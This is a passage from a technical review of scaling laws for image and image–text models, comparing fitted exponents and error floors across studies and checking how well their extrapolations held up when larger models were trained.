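| 8 × 8 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 3.13 nats | 602 nats | 1.9 × 10^3 |
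| 16 × 16 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 2.64 nats | 2,026 nats | 1.7 × 10^10 |
| 32 × 32 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 2.21 nats | 6,806 nats | 2.7 × 10^26 |

The floors come from the compute fits. In every row, the exponent is smaller for compute than for network size, as the model above implies, because extra compute is split between more images and a larger network. A petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, and ViT-G/14 took about 700 petaflop-days by the count in the earlier table. The compute listed in the last column is so much larger that a near-perfect model of this kind is far out of reach, even for thumbnails of 32 pixels on a side.

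Henighan and colleagues read this floor as the entropy of the images, which assumes that an unlimited transformer with unlimited data could model them exactly. They checked the value by estimating the floor a second way, from networks trained on different amounts of data. They got 599 nats instead of 602 for the smallest images, and 2,013 instead of 2,023 for the next size. (Their summary table gives 2,026 for the second compute estimate.)

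The two estimates of the entropy floor agree within 0.5%, which is good for an estimate of entropy. But they still differ by three nats, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the claim that models with a billion parameters come within a few nats of a perfect model of 8 × 8 images.

The laws that Henighan and colleagues fitted for dataset size and for compute cross if extended far enough. A network that sees each of D images once should not beat a fully trained network that can reuse the same images, so the dataset-size law sets a lower limit on the error. Past the crossing, the compute law predicts errors below that limit, so at least one of the laws must fail before then. Henighan and colleagues could not say which. They suspected that training becomes more efficient as networks grow, until one pass over the data is enough, and that the compute curve then bends to follow the dataset-size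 curve. They also could not place the crossing accurately, because changing the exponent that relates the best network size to compute by 5% moved it a long way.

Henighan and colleagues also fine-tuned their 32 × 32 image-generation models to classify ImageNet photographs of the same size. Classification error kept falling as a pure power law of network size, with no clear floor, well past the point where the generation loss had flattened. The larger networks had therefore still learned something useful, and a floor fitted to the pretraining loss should not be used to forecast where classification will stop improving.

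The later paper *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* fits a single power-law term to the test loss, with no term for the floor, but still treats the fit as the part of the loss above the floor. Unless the floor was subtracted from the measurements before fitting, the exponent is the slope of the total loss rather than b.

### Contrastive training on images and captions

The studies described so far each used one main collection of training images, but Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) compared two such collections in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*. They trained CLIP models, which can classify photographs without labelled examples (zero-shot classification) by choosing the category whose written description best matches the image.

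"Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language-Image Learning" trained networks ranging from ViT-B/32 to ViT-g/14 on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion image–text pairs from the public LAION collections. Training lasted for 3, 13 or 34 billion samples seen, with a separate run and learning-rate schedule for each length. The paper compared these networks with three models that OpenAI had trained on WIT, a private set of 400 million pairs. It divided the range of compute into bins, kept the best model in each, and fitted a pure power law to those models.

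| Test | Exponent b, LAION | Exponent b, WIT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot error | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Five harder variants of ImageNet, zero-shot error | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Finding the right image for a caption, COCO | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Finding the right image for a caption, Flickr30K | 0.19 | 0.10 |

On ImageNet classification, error falls faster with compute for models trained on WIT than for those trained on LAION, but the order reverses on retrieval. Halving the ImageNet error would take about 76 times the compute at WIT's exponent and about 550 times at LAION's. Cherti and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the datasets were assembled. WIT's curation may have favoured ImageNet's categories, while LAION's creators kept image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model had scored as well matched, which may suit retrieval.

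One weakness of the comparison is that the WIT line is fitted to three models that differ only in network size, whereas the models behind the LAION line also differ in dataset size and training length. The published accuracies allow a fairer comparison. Going from B/32 to L/14 with about 400 million pairs and 13 billion samples seen, ImageNet error fell from 36.7% to 24.5% with WIT and from 37.1% to 27.3% with LAION. Because the networks and the number of samples are the same, the ratio of LAION's drop in log error to WIT's, about 0.76, is also the ratio of their exponents. If WIT's exponent is 0.16, LAION's is about 0.12. Most of the difference on ImageNet remains, though this result still depends on three networks per dataset.

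These frontier exponents also don't show the effect of extra data at a fixed training length. With 3 or 13 billion samples seen, increasing the dataset from 400 million to 2 billion pairs either didn't improve B/32 and B/16 or made them slightly worse. With 34 billion, the larger dataset clearly helped. Conversely, training L/14 for longer barely improved retrieval unless the dataset also grew beyond 400 million pairs. Cherti and colleagues acknowledge that they had few points to fit and could not fully tune the largest runs, but they still used the fits to predict the accuracy of larger models.

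*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* later applied the same approach to two training methods on three open datasets of 1.4 billion pairs each. It recommends comparing whole fitted curves because comparing a few selected models can be misleading, especially when all of them are small.

### One hundred billion image–text pairs

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) used the largest number of distinct images. The Google DeepMind team collected 100 billion image–text pairs from the web and drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion. On each set, they trained three sizes of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, for up to 100 billion examples. A run of 100 billion examples passed through the smallest set 100 times and the full set once.

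They cooled each run down at nine points between 3 and 100 billion examples seen and fitted a separate curve to each combination of network and dataset. The dataset stays fixed within each curve, so x is the number of examples seen. The table gives results for the largest network, ViT-H/14, with about 600 million parameters. Only the last column, which compares the final errors across datasets, describes dataset size.

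| Test | Distinct pairs | Final error | Fitted exponent b | Fitted floor c | Local exponent for dataset size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 1 billion | 29.6% | 0.36 | 26.7% | |
| | 10 billion | 25.6% | 0.64 | 24.5% | 0.06 |
| | 100 billion | 24.9% | 0.52 | 23.3% | 0.01 |
| Dollar Street, guessing where a photograph is from | 1 billion | 64.6% | 0.30 | 61.0% | |
| | 10 billion | 59.1% | 0.56 | 56.4% | 0.04 |
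| | 100 billion | 53.7% | 0.64 | 52.5% | 0.04 |
| Google Landmarks, zero-shot | 1 billion | 48.1% | 0.52 | 46.0% | |
| | 10 billion | 40.1% | 1.34 | 39.0% | 0.08 |
| | 100 billion | 38.8% | 0.80 | 36.8% | 0.01 |

The measured ImageNet error fell by 0.7 points, whereas an exponent of 0.52 for dataset size predicts that ten times as many images would remove 70% of the excess error. The landmark results show that the fitted exponents also vary too much between neighbouring datasets to be a stable property, and the trade-off between b and c is a likely cause. Wang and colleagues give the power law with a floor as their general formula but follow the fitting recipe of *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, so they may have used M4, which gives larger exponents.

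The final errors are firmer evidence. On standard benchmarks such as ImageNet and COCO, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in error between training on 10 billion and 100 billion pairs (p = 0.9), and the fitted constants did not differ significantly either (p = 0.09). The larger dataset did significantly improve results on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising household objects and places from around the world (p = 0.002). On Dollar Street, ViT-L/16 reached 41.7% accuracy after one pass through 100 billion pairs, compared with 35.9% after ten passes through 10 billion.

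Rare subjects probably explain the difference. Ten billion web images contain plenty of dogs and strawberries, but few pictures of any one region's household goods. The same network's error can therefore level off on ImageNet while it keeps falling on another test. The ImageNet result also applies to nearly unfiltered, multilingual data. Filtering for well-matched English captions improved scores on the standard benchmarks but lowered them on the cultural ones.

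### Satellite images

Specialised images are a harder test of these methods because there are fewer earlier results to guide the training. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), Wickrema, Mace and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation trained a 1.8-billion-parameter Vision Transformer to fill in hidden parts of satellite images. They had over a million scenes, each large enough to cut into about 4,000 tiles. Each larger dataset contained all the scenes of the smaller ones, and every run had the same number of steps, so the dataset size x is the number of distinct scenes. The smallest dataset had 5,000 scenes. The paper gives the size of the largest as 100,000 in one place and one million in others.

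The reported exponent of 0.03, with an R² of 0.94, comes from three of the six runs. The other three stopped improving early, at a much higher loss, and including them lowers R² to 0.18. Wickrema and colleagues treated those three as training failures and planned to repeat them with new seeds. That diagnosis is reasonable, but fitting a straight line to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for detecting a bad fit.

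They state the law as a power law with a floor but fit a straight line to the logarithms of loss and dataset size, which sets the floor to zero. If the loss has a floor, the part above it falls faster than the fitted exponent of 0.03 implies. Short training could also have lowered the fitted exponent. A run of 300,000 steps with 512 tiles per step, the largest batch in their separate batch-size test, would use about 150 million tiles. A dataset of 100,000 scenes holds about 400 million, so much of it would go unused.

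The exponent is too small to be useful for planning. Wickrema and colleagues suggest inverting the formula to find how many scenes a target loss requires, which means raising the difference between the loss and its floor to the power −1/0.03, or about −33. A 1% error in that difference changes the answer by about 40%. They also varied network size from 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found an exponent of about zero. They again used the same training length for every network, which they note may have left the larger ones undertrained.

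### Which exponents can be compared

The table lists these studies and adds the ImageNet experiment of Hestness and colleagues. An asterisk marks constants calculated from published errors instead of taken from a published fit.

| Study | What x counts | Range | Measure | Exponent b | Floor c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Distinct images | 25 to 800 per category; networks up to 121 million parameters | ImageNet top-1 error | 0.31 | Set to 0 |
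| Sun and colleagues | Distinct images, with training length rising in step | 10 to 300 million images; one ResNet | COCO detection, 100 minus score | 0.03* | Set to 0 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Compute | Under 1 to over 10,000 core-days; 5 million to 1.8 billion parameters | ImageNet ten-shot error | About 0.27* | About 12%* |
| Henighan and colleagues | Compute | About 100 million images; ten thousand to about a billion parameters | Cross-entropy of generated pixels | 0.10 to 0.19 | 2.21 to 3.13 nats |
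| Cherti and colleagues, LAION | Compute | 80 million to 2 billion pairs; 3 to 34 billion samples seen | ImageNet zero-shot error | 0.11 | Set to 0 |
| Cherti and colleagues, WIT | Compute | 400 million pairs; three networks | ImageNet zero-shot error | 0.16 | Set to 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Examples seen | 3 to 100 billion examples; ViT-H/14 | ImageNet zero-shot error | 0.36 to 0.64 | 23.3% to 26.7% |
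| Wickrema and colleagues | Distinct scenes | 5,000 to 100,000 or 1 million scenes; 1.8 billion parameters | Loss on hidden image parts | 0.03 | Set to 0 |

The two rows from Cherti and colleagues are the easiest to compare with each other, since they share the axis, the measure and the formula. Their LAION exponent of 0.11 can be compared more roughly with the local exponents of 0.13 to 0.17 on Zhai and colleagues' frontier between errors of 42% and 20%. Both are slopes of ImageNet error against compute with no floor subtracted, though one test uses ten labelled images per category and the other uses none. The 0.11 is not comparable with the 0.27 in the table, which was calculated with a floor subtracted.

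Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of 0.31 and Wickrema and colleagues found one of 0.03, both by fitting the same formula against dataset size. The first exponent describes classification error and the second a reconstruction loss that probably has a large floor, so the difference does not show that satellite images are ten times harder to learn from. The exponents of Henighan and colleagues can be compared with one another across image sizes, but not with those in any other row of the table.

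## How extrapolations have fared when larger models were trained

Most published held-out tests on image models extrapolate to only twice the largest x used in the fit, so small prediction errors are weaker evidence for the fits than they seem. On a curve with a local exponent of 0.2, doubling x lowers the model's error by 13%. A prediction of no improvement would typically be off by about 9% over points spread evenly along that doubling. A few tests extrapolate to four to six times the largest fitted x, and one extrapolates to several hundred times.

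### Doubling the number of images seen

The largest benchmark, from *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, covers six networks pretrained on JFT-300M: two ResNets, two Vision Transformers and two MLP-Mixers. The researchers measured each network's few-shot error on ImageNet, CIFAR-100, a set of 200 bird species and Caltech101 (photographs of objects in 101 categories), using 5, 10 and 25 labelled images per category, which gave 72 curves. They fitted each formula to the first half of the range of x and scored its predictions on the second half. M4 gave the best predictions on more than 70% of the image tasks.

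The 72 curves are far from independent, because each network contributes 12 of them. The horizontal axis also stops where the error stops falling. The researchers found that repeated images help about as much as new ones up to that point, so the test leaves out overfitting.

Caballero and colleagues added their own function, a power law with one break, to the comparison. The last two columns of the table summarise the misses they list for the 18 ImageNet curves, as a percentage of the error being predicted.

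| Formula | Constants fitted | Share of the 72 curves where it predicted best | Median miss, ImageNet | Largest miss, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 2 | 3% | 9.2% | 14.2% |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 4% | 9.2% | 14.2% |
| M3 | 3 | 10% | 4.4% | 10.3% |
| M4 | 4 | 14% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Power law with one break | 6 | 69% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

M4's share of wins fell from over 70% to 14% when a stronger formula was added to the comparison, so the size of each formula's misses is more informative than its share of wins. When the error is 25%, the one-break formula is typically off by 0.1 percentage points, M4 by 0.4 and the power law with a floor by 2.3. The one-break formula and M4 are both accurate enough for deciding whether to double a training run.

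The power law with a floor did badly partly because of how the benchmark fitted it. On 57 of the 72 curves, its miss equals that of the pure power law to three significant figures, as happens when the fitted floor is zero or nearly zero. The benchmark's misfit measure, described earlier, favours low floors. Its optimiser also adjusted the floor by gradient descent with a learning rate of 10^(-7), so the floor may have barely moved from its starting value. The floor improved the prediction on all 15 other curves. For one ResNet on CIFAR-100, it cut the miss from 7.4% to 1.2%. A better search over the same three constants might bring the predictions much closer to M4's in accuracy.

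The extra constants of the one-break formula let it follow a curve that steepens after the guessing region and later flattens, but they can also make it fit noise. On five curves, it predicted worse than even the pure power law, missing by 15% to 21% compared with the power law's 8% to 14%. All five curves come from MLP-Mixers tested on Caltech101, where the uncertainty in the reported misses is among the largest in the benchmark.

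Caballero and colleagues also tested their formula on the compute frontier of Zhai and colleagues. Its predictions of ten-shot ImageNet error were off by 1.0%, compared with 1.9% for the shifted power law with a floor that Zhai and colleagues had used. For error after fine-tuning, the two formulas were off by 0.9% and 1.1%, respectively. The stated uncertainties overlap both times, so these points give little reason to prefer the Caballero formula, which has more constants.

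A further test extrapolates tenfold along the x-axis, again for MLP-Mixers evaluated on ImageNet. In Caballero and colleagues' plot, the held-out points lie close to the predicted curve. This shows that a tenfold extrapolation can work, but it is weaker evidence of how often one will, since the test covers only one of the benchmark's three families of network.

No formula can predict a sharp change of slope that lies well beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues showed this with a small transformer that learned to add four-digit numbers. Its curve changes slope at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate past the change only when the fit included runs with at least 720. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points up to about 415. Klug and Heckel's image-reconstruction curves flatten at a few thousand images, and a team with only a few hundred would probably have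 had no warning.

### Dataset size and training length in one formula

A formula with a single x cannot predict what happens when a team trains for longer without collecting more images. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that takes dataset size, training steps and model size as separate inputs. Near the best attainable error, it reduces to a floor plus one power-law term for each input:

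E = c + a₁ x₁^(-b₁) + a₂ x₂^(-b₂) + …

Away from that region, the formula allows for breaks in the power law, an upper limit on error at the level of random guessing, and a term that raises the error when a network overfits. This term lets it describe cases such as ViT-L/16 overfitting on 30 million images.

The test used 23 image tasks. In 21 of them, dataset size and training steps both varied for a single network. The other two tasks reused results from Zhai and colleagues, and model size varied as well. The new formula gave the best predictions on 14 of the 23 tasks. On ImageNet, its prediction error was 0.3% to 0.9% when two quantities varied and 1.7% when all three did. On the bird dataset, with all three varying, the prediction error was 4.0%.

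The new formula was compared with four others. Only one came from earlier work, a language-model formula in which repeated data gradually stops helping but never hurts. Its predictions were off by 22% to 43% on the two-input ImageNet tasks. The other three were simplified versions of the new formula. The best of these was off by 2.2% on the three-input ImageNet task, compared with 1.7% for the full version, so simplifying the formula kept most of the improvement over the language-model formula.

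The full formula predicts better than the three simplified versions because it builds in how the inputs interact, for example that a shortage of images sets a limit that extra training steps cannot remove. Flexibility alone can't explain the difference, because Caballero and colleagues prove that all four can approximate the same surfaces if given enough breaks.

The paper's tenfold extrapolation in several inputs at once used sparse parity, an artificial logic problem, instead of images. Results on the same problem showed that a fit can predict beyond a break only if the fitted runs come close enough to it. This requirement is stricter with several inputs, because a team can have runs with many images and runs with many steps but none with both.

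### Up to six times the training compute

*Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* tests predictions on separately trained larger models. It compares CLIP with MaMMUT, a similar model that also learns to write captions. The researchers trained 15 sizes of each on up to 3.07 billion image–text pairs, retuning the batch size, learning rate and warm-up for each run. They fitted a shifted power law with a floor to the compute frontier below a cut-off, compared the fit with the runs above it, and then repeated the fits with c set to zero.

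The table gives zero-shot ImageNet error for the lower of two cut-offs. All the held-out runs used 3.07 billion samples except the first MaMMUT run, which used 1.28 billion.

| Held-out model | Compute relative to the cut-off | Measured error | Predicted with a floor (95% interval) | Predicted with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/16 | 1.6 times | 23.9% | 25.3% (24.5–26.2%) | 23.1% |
| CLIP L/14 | 2.1 times | 23.4% | 24.7% (23.8–25.6%) | 22.2% |
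| CLIP H/14 | 4.6 times | 21.6% | 22.7% (21.6–23.9%) | 19.4% |
| MaMMUT L/14, shorter run | 1.0 times | 25.1% | 25.7% (25.2–26.3%) | 24.3% |
| MaMMUT L/14 | 2.5 times | 21.6% | 22.7% (21.9–23.5%) | 20.5% |
| MaMMUT H/14 | 5.7 times | 20.6% | 20.3% (19.3–21.3%) | 17.5% |

With no error floor (c = 0), every prediction was too optimistic, and predictions were further off the farther they extrapolated, reaching 3.1 percentage points for the largest MaMMUT model. With a floor, five of the six predictions were too pessimistic, but none was off by more than 1.4 points.

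Four of the six measured errors fall outside the 95% intervals, and a fifth is on the edge. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the fitted constants. Doubling the cut-off brought more large runs into the fit and lowered the typical gap between predicted and measured error from 1.3 to 0.6 points for CLIP, but left it at 0.8 for MaMMUT.

The fits were better at ranking the two methods than at predicting their errors. They predicted lower error for CLIP at small compute budgets and for MaMMUT at large ones, with the crossover in the same tenfold range of compute on all three training datasets. The larger runs confirmed the crossover.

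The researchers then predicted the error of models trained on 12.8 billion samples, 4.2 times as many as in the longest runs used in the fit. For CLIP L/14, the fit gave an error of 20.4%, and another group that had already trained that model on the same data had measured 20.8%. For MaMMUT L/14, the fit gave 18.0%, with an interval of 17.4% to 18.5%, but the researchers measured 19.7% when they trained it. MaMMUT had a lower error than CLIP, but by 1.1 points instead of the predicted 2.4.

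They attribute MaMMUT's shortfall to repetition, because its run made about nine passes through its dataset, while the runs used for the fit made at most two or three. This is plausible, but the CLIP run also made nine passes and missed its prediction by only 0.4 points. Repetition would have to hurt MaMMUT much more than CLIP to explain the difference.

Another possible explanation is that the compute fit was too optimistic. A second fit in the same paper, which uses samples seen instead of compute, predicts an error of about 20.2% for a MaMMUT L/14 trained on 12.3 billion samples. This is slightly above the measured 19.7%, even though the fit makes no allowance for the extra passes. The two fits are based on the same collection of runs, yet their predictions for this model differ by about two points. Deciding between the explanations would require an open dataset of about 12.8 billion distinct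 pairs.

The forecast did lead to a good model. However, the scaling experiments for all the datasets and schedules took about 2.3 million GPU-hours, compared with 35,300 for training the final MaMMUT. Such a study is worth the compute only if people use the curves for much more than one training run, or for a run much larger than this one.

### A 2-billion-parameter encoder for satellite data

The longest extrapolation tested by training models at the predicted scale comes from satellite data. In *TESSERA v2*, Ball, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained encoders that turn a year of radar and optical measurements of one 10-metre square of ground into a list of numbers, which simple classifiers use for tasks such as identifying crops. The encoder receives one pixel's measurements over time without the surrounding image, so the results may not apply to photographs.

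Ball and colleagues trained 395 models, with encoders of 7 to 278 million parameters, at nine levels of compute. They scored each model on 15 tasks, on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect result. At each compute level, they fitted a parabola to the scores against the logarithm of encoder size and took its peak as the best size. The best encoder size grew as compute to the power 0.36 and the best dataset size as compute to the power 0.63. With ten times the compute, the best encoder is therefore 2.3 times as large and the best dataset 4.3 times as large.

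Ball and colleagues followed this rule to train three much larger encoders, which scored 0.572 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.596 at one billion and 0.608 at two billion. They report that all three scores fall on the curve extrapolated from the small models.

The largest encoder has 7.4 times as many parameters as any in the fit and trained on 4.4 times as many pixels. By the paper's formula, its training took about 6 × 10^21 operations, roughly 850 times the highest compute level in the fit. The compute ratio is so much larger than the other two because no run in the fit combined the fit's largest encoder with its largest dataset.

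The forecast depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In the small runs, the best score rose by about 0.089 for each tenfold increase in compute, up to a maximum of 0.54. Extending that straight line to 850 times as much compute predicts a score of about 0.80, but the two-billion-parameter encoder scored 0.608. Its gain over the best small run was only 0.023 per tenfold increase, about a quarter of what the line predicts. A curve that passes through the large models has to flatten well before it reaches them.

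The rule for encoder size is harder to confirm. Ball and colleagues trained one encoder size at each of the three large budgets, so the results do not show whether a smaller encoder with more data would have scored higher. Noise also makes the largest models hard to compare. Going from one to two billion parameters raised the score by 0.012, but the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.008, measured on the smaller models.

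### The nine percent floor and ViT-22B

Older forecasts can be compared with other teams' later results, although those teams rarely used the same training recipe. In 2021, Zhai and colleagues published a curve for fine-tuned ImageNet error that levels off at 9%. Their largest model, ViT-G/14, had an error of 9.55%. If the curve was right, extra compute could lower that error by at most 0.55 points.

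In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained ViT-22B, a Vision Transformer with 22 billion parameters, on about four billion JFT images. It has 12 times as many parameters as ViT-G/14 and took roughly six to seven times as much compute to train. A linear classifier trained on its frozen features, using the full ImageNet training set, had an error of 10.5%.

That result does not test either of the 2021 curves. One curve describes fine-tuned networks and the other describes ten-shot classifiers, while the result comes from a linear classifier trained on all of ImageNet, which is an intermediate case. Dehghani and colleagues also changed the architecture, partly to keep training stable at that size. Even a matching measurement would have been a weak test of the fine-tuning curve, because the curve leaves so little room for improvement that differences in how well the models were tuned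 could hide any gain.

Changes to the training recipe brought the error down to the 9% floor without a larger network. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-G/14 many times with different settings and averaged the weights of the resulting networks into a "model soup" with an error of 9.06%. With the exponent of 0.35 that Zhai and colleagues published for fine-tuning, getting that close to 9% by adding compute alone would take several hundred times as much. In 2023, a team reported 8.9%, just below the floor, for an image–text model trained with a new optimiser, Lion.

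The 9% floor therefore predicted ImageNet results two years later fairly well, but it was a poor guide to the resources needed to reach that level. The Lion result shows that the floor was not an absolute limit. Wrong and ambiguous labels also hold back improvement in this range, so the agreement does not confirm that the curve had the right shape.

### A forecast from the historical record

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues made a much longer extrapolation in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). They collected the errors and training compute of published models and fitted curves to the data. The best ImageNet error at the time was 11.5%. Their power law implied that reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times as much compute and cost around $100 billion.

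If that improvement takes 100,000 times as much compute, the power law has an exponent of about 0.07, assuming error has no floor. At that rate, reducing error from 11.5% to 9.55% would take about 13 times as much compute. ViT-G/14 reached 9.55% the following year with about 6 × 10^22 operations, fewer than the roughly 10^23 that Thompson and colleagues had estimated for the 11.5% model. The forecast therefore overestimated the compute needed for this first step by a factor of ten or more.

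The 5% error target is a poor test of the forecast because about 6% of ImageNet validation labels are wrong. The power law had no term for label errors, so it would have predicted a finite cost for reaching any error rate above zero.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) separated the effect of better methods from that of more compute and data. They estimated that better methods had contributed about as much as additional compute to progress on ImageNet, and that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy had halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

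If the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months, it falls by a factor of about 100 over five years. At the ends of the interval for the halving time, the factor is about 5 or 30,000. Better methods could therefore change a five-year forecast more than any plausible error in b.

A curve fitted to one recipe predicts what that recipe would achieve with more images or compute, which a laboratory needs to know before starting a large run. The historical record is more relevant to predicting the best error anyone will reach by a certain year, because researchers will keep changing their methods. A curve for a single recipe underestimates that progress, as long as the error is well above its floor.

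Extrapolations can also be too optimistic. Among past models, newer ones tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a fit that ignores methods overestimates the effect of compute. A team that adds compute without changing its methods will then improve less than the fit predicts. Thompson and colleagues' forecast was too pessimistic despite this bias, which suggests that methods improved unusually fast just after 2020 or that differences between the collected models had flattened the fitted slope.

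### What to add to a fit before predicting a larger run

Fitting the points twice, with and without a floor, gives a rough idea of the uncertainty. The measured error lay between the two predictions in five of the six CLIP and MaMMUT tests and in the earlier forecasts for ViT-L/16, but not in those for ViT-B/16. The two predictions therefore don't give a guaranteed range.

The range should also include fits with other formulas and, if the runs allow it, with a different horizontal axis. For MaMMUT, the forecast based on compute and the one based on samples seen differed by two points, which was more than the width of either fit's 95% interval. To decide how much data to buy, the forecaster should convert each fit into a number of images.

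The small runs also have to use the recipe planned for the large one. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* repeated its fits with a constant learning rate, which saves 98% of the compute because one long run supplies the points for every training length. The constants for zero-shot ImageNet error changed a great deal:

| Model | Learning rate | Exponent b | Floor c |
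|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Falls to zero | 0.227 | 11.1% |
| CLIP | Constant | 0.168 | 12.1% |
| MaMMUT | Falls to zero | 0.233 | 7.6% |
| MaMMUT | Constant | 0.379 | 19.8% |

Both sets of fits rank MaMMUT above CLIP at the larger budgets tested, so the runs that used less compute were good enough to choose between the methods there. But they were no use for predicting how low the error could go. The MaMMUT model trained on 12.8 billion samples reached an error of 19.7%, already slightly below the floor from the constant-rate fit, and few people would expect that to be the lowest MaMMUT can reach.

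If the large run is still a year or two away, training methods will probably improve in the meantime. Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate implies that 18 months of progress has the same effect as about four times the compute, with a range from less than twice to more than 20 times. This estimate is for the field as a whole, so it does not apply to a team that keeps its old methods. A team that adopts new ones should check the gain at two or more model sizes, since an advantage measured on small models may shrink on larger ones.

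Next, the team needs to check whether enough distinct images exist for the planned run. The forecast is safest when some of the fitted runs made about as many passes through their data as the planned run will. If none did, the team can train some small models for many passes on small subsets and fit a formula that treats dataset size and training steps separately.

Training data can run out even in a field with abundant raw data. Ball and colleagues had 3.42 million training patches of 64 by 64 pixels, or 14.0 billion pixels. Their largest encoder trained on about 14 billion pixels, essentially the whole collection in a single pass. A larger run would need new patches or a second pass, and the fitted curve doesn't account for the cost of collecting patches or any penalty for repeating them.

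Even an accurate forecast of pretraining loss is of little use if the loss doesn't track performance on the tasks people need the model for, such as crop mapping. Across the 395 satellite models, pretraining loss had a correlation of only −0.18 with the score on the 15 tasks. Among models with similar compute, the rank correlations were also weak, ranging from −0.25 to 0.07. Ball and colleagues estimate that someone who chose models by their loss would need about 3.5 times as much compute (interval 2.6 to 5.5) to match the scores of someone who chose by task performance.

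The task score depends on how people use the features. On a set of city-mapping tasks, a competing model called OlmoEarth scored slightly higher than TESSERA v2 with a linear classifier that used the features at a single point, but slightly lower with a small network that also used the surrounding area.

The benefit of a larger model also has to justify the computation needed to run it. Applying the two-billion-parameter encoder once to a year of data for the whole planet would take one H100 processor about 100 years. Ball and colleagues therefore trained a 44-million-parameter model to imitate its output. The small model scored 0.593, compared with 0.608 for the large one, and needs about two processor-years for the same job.
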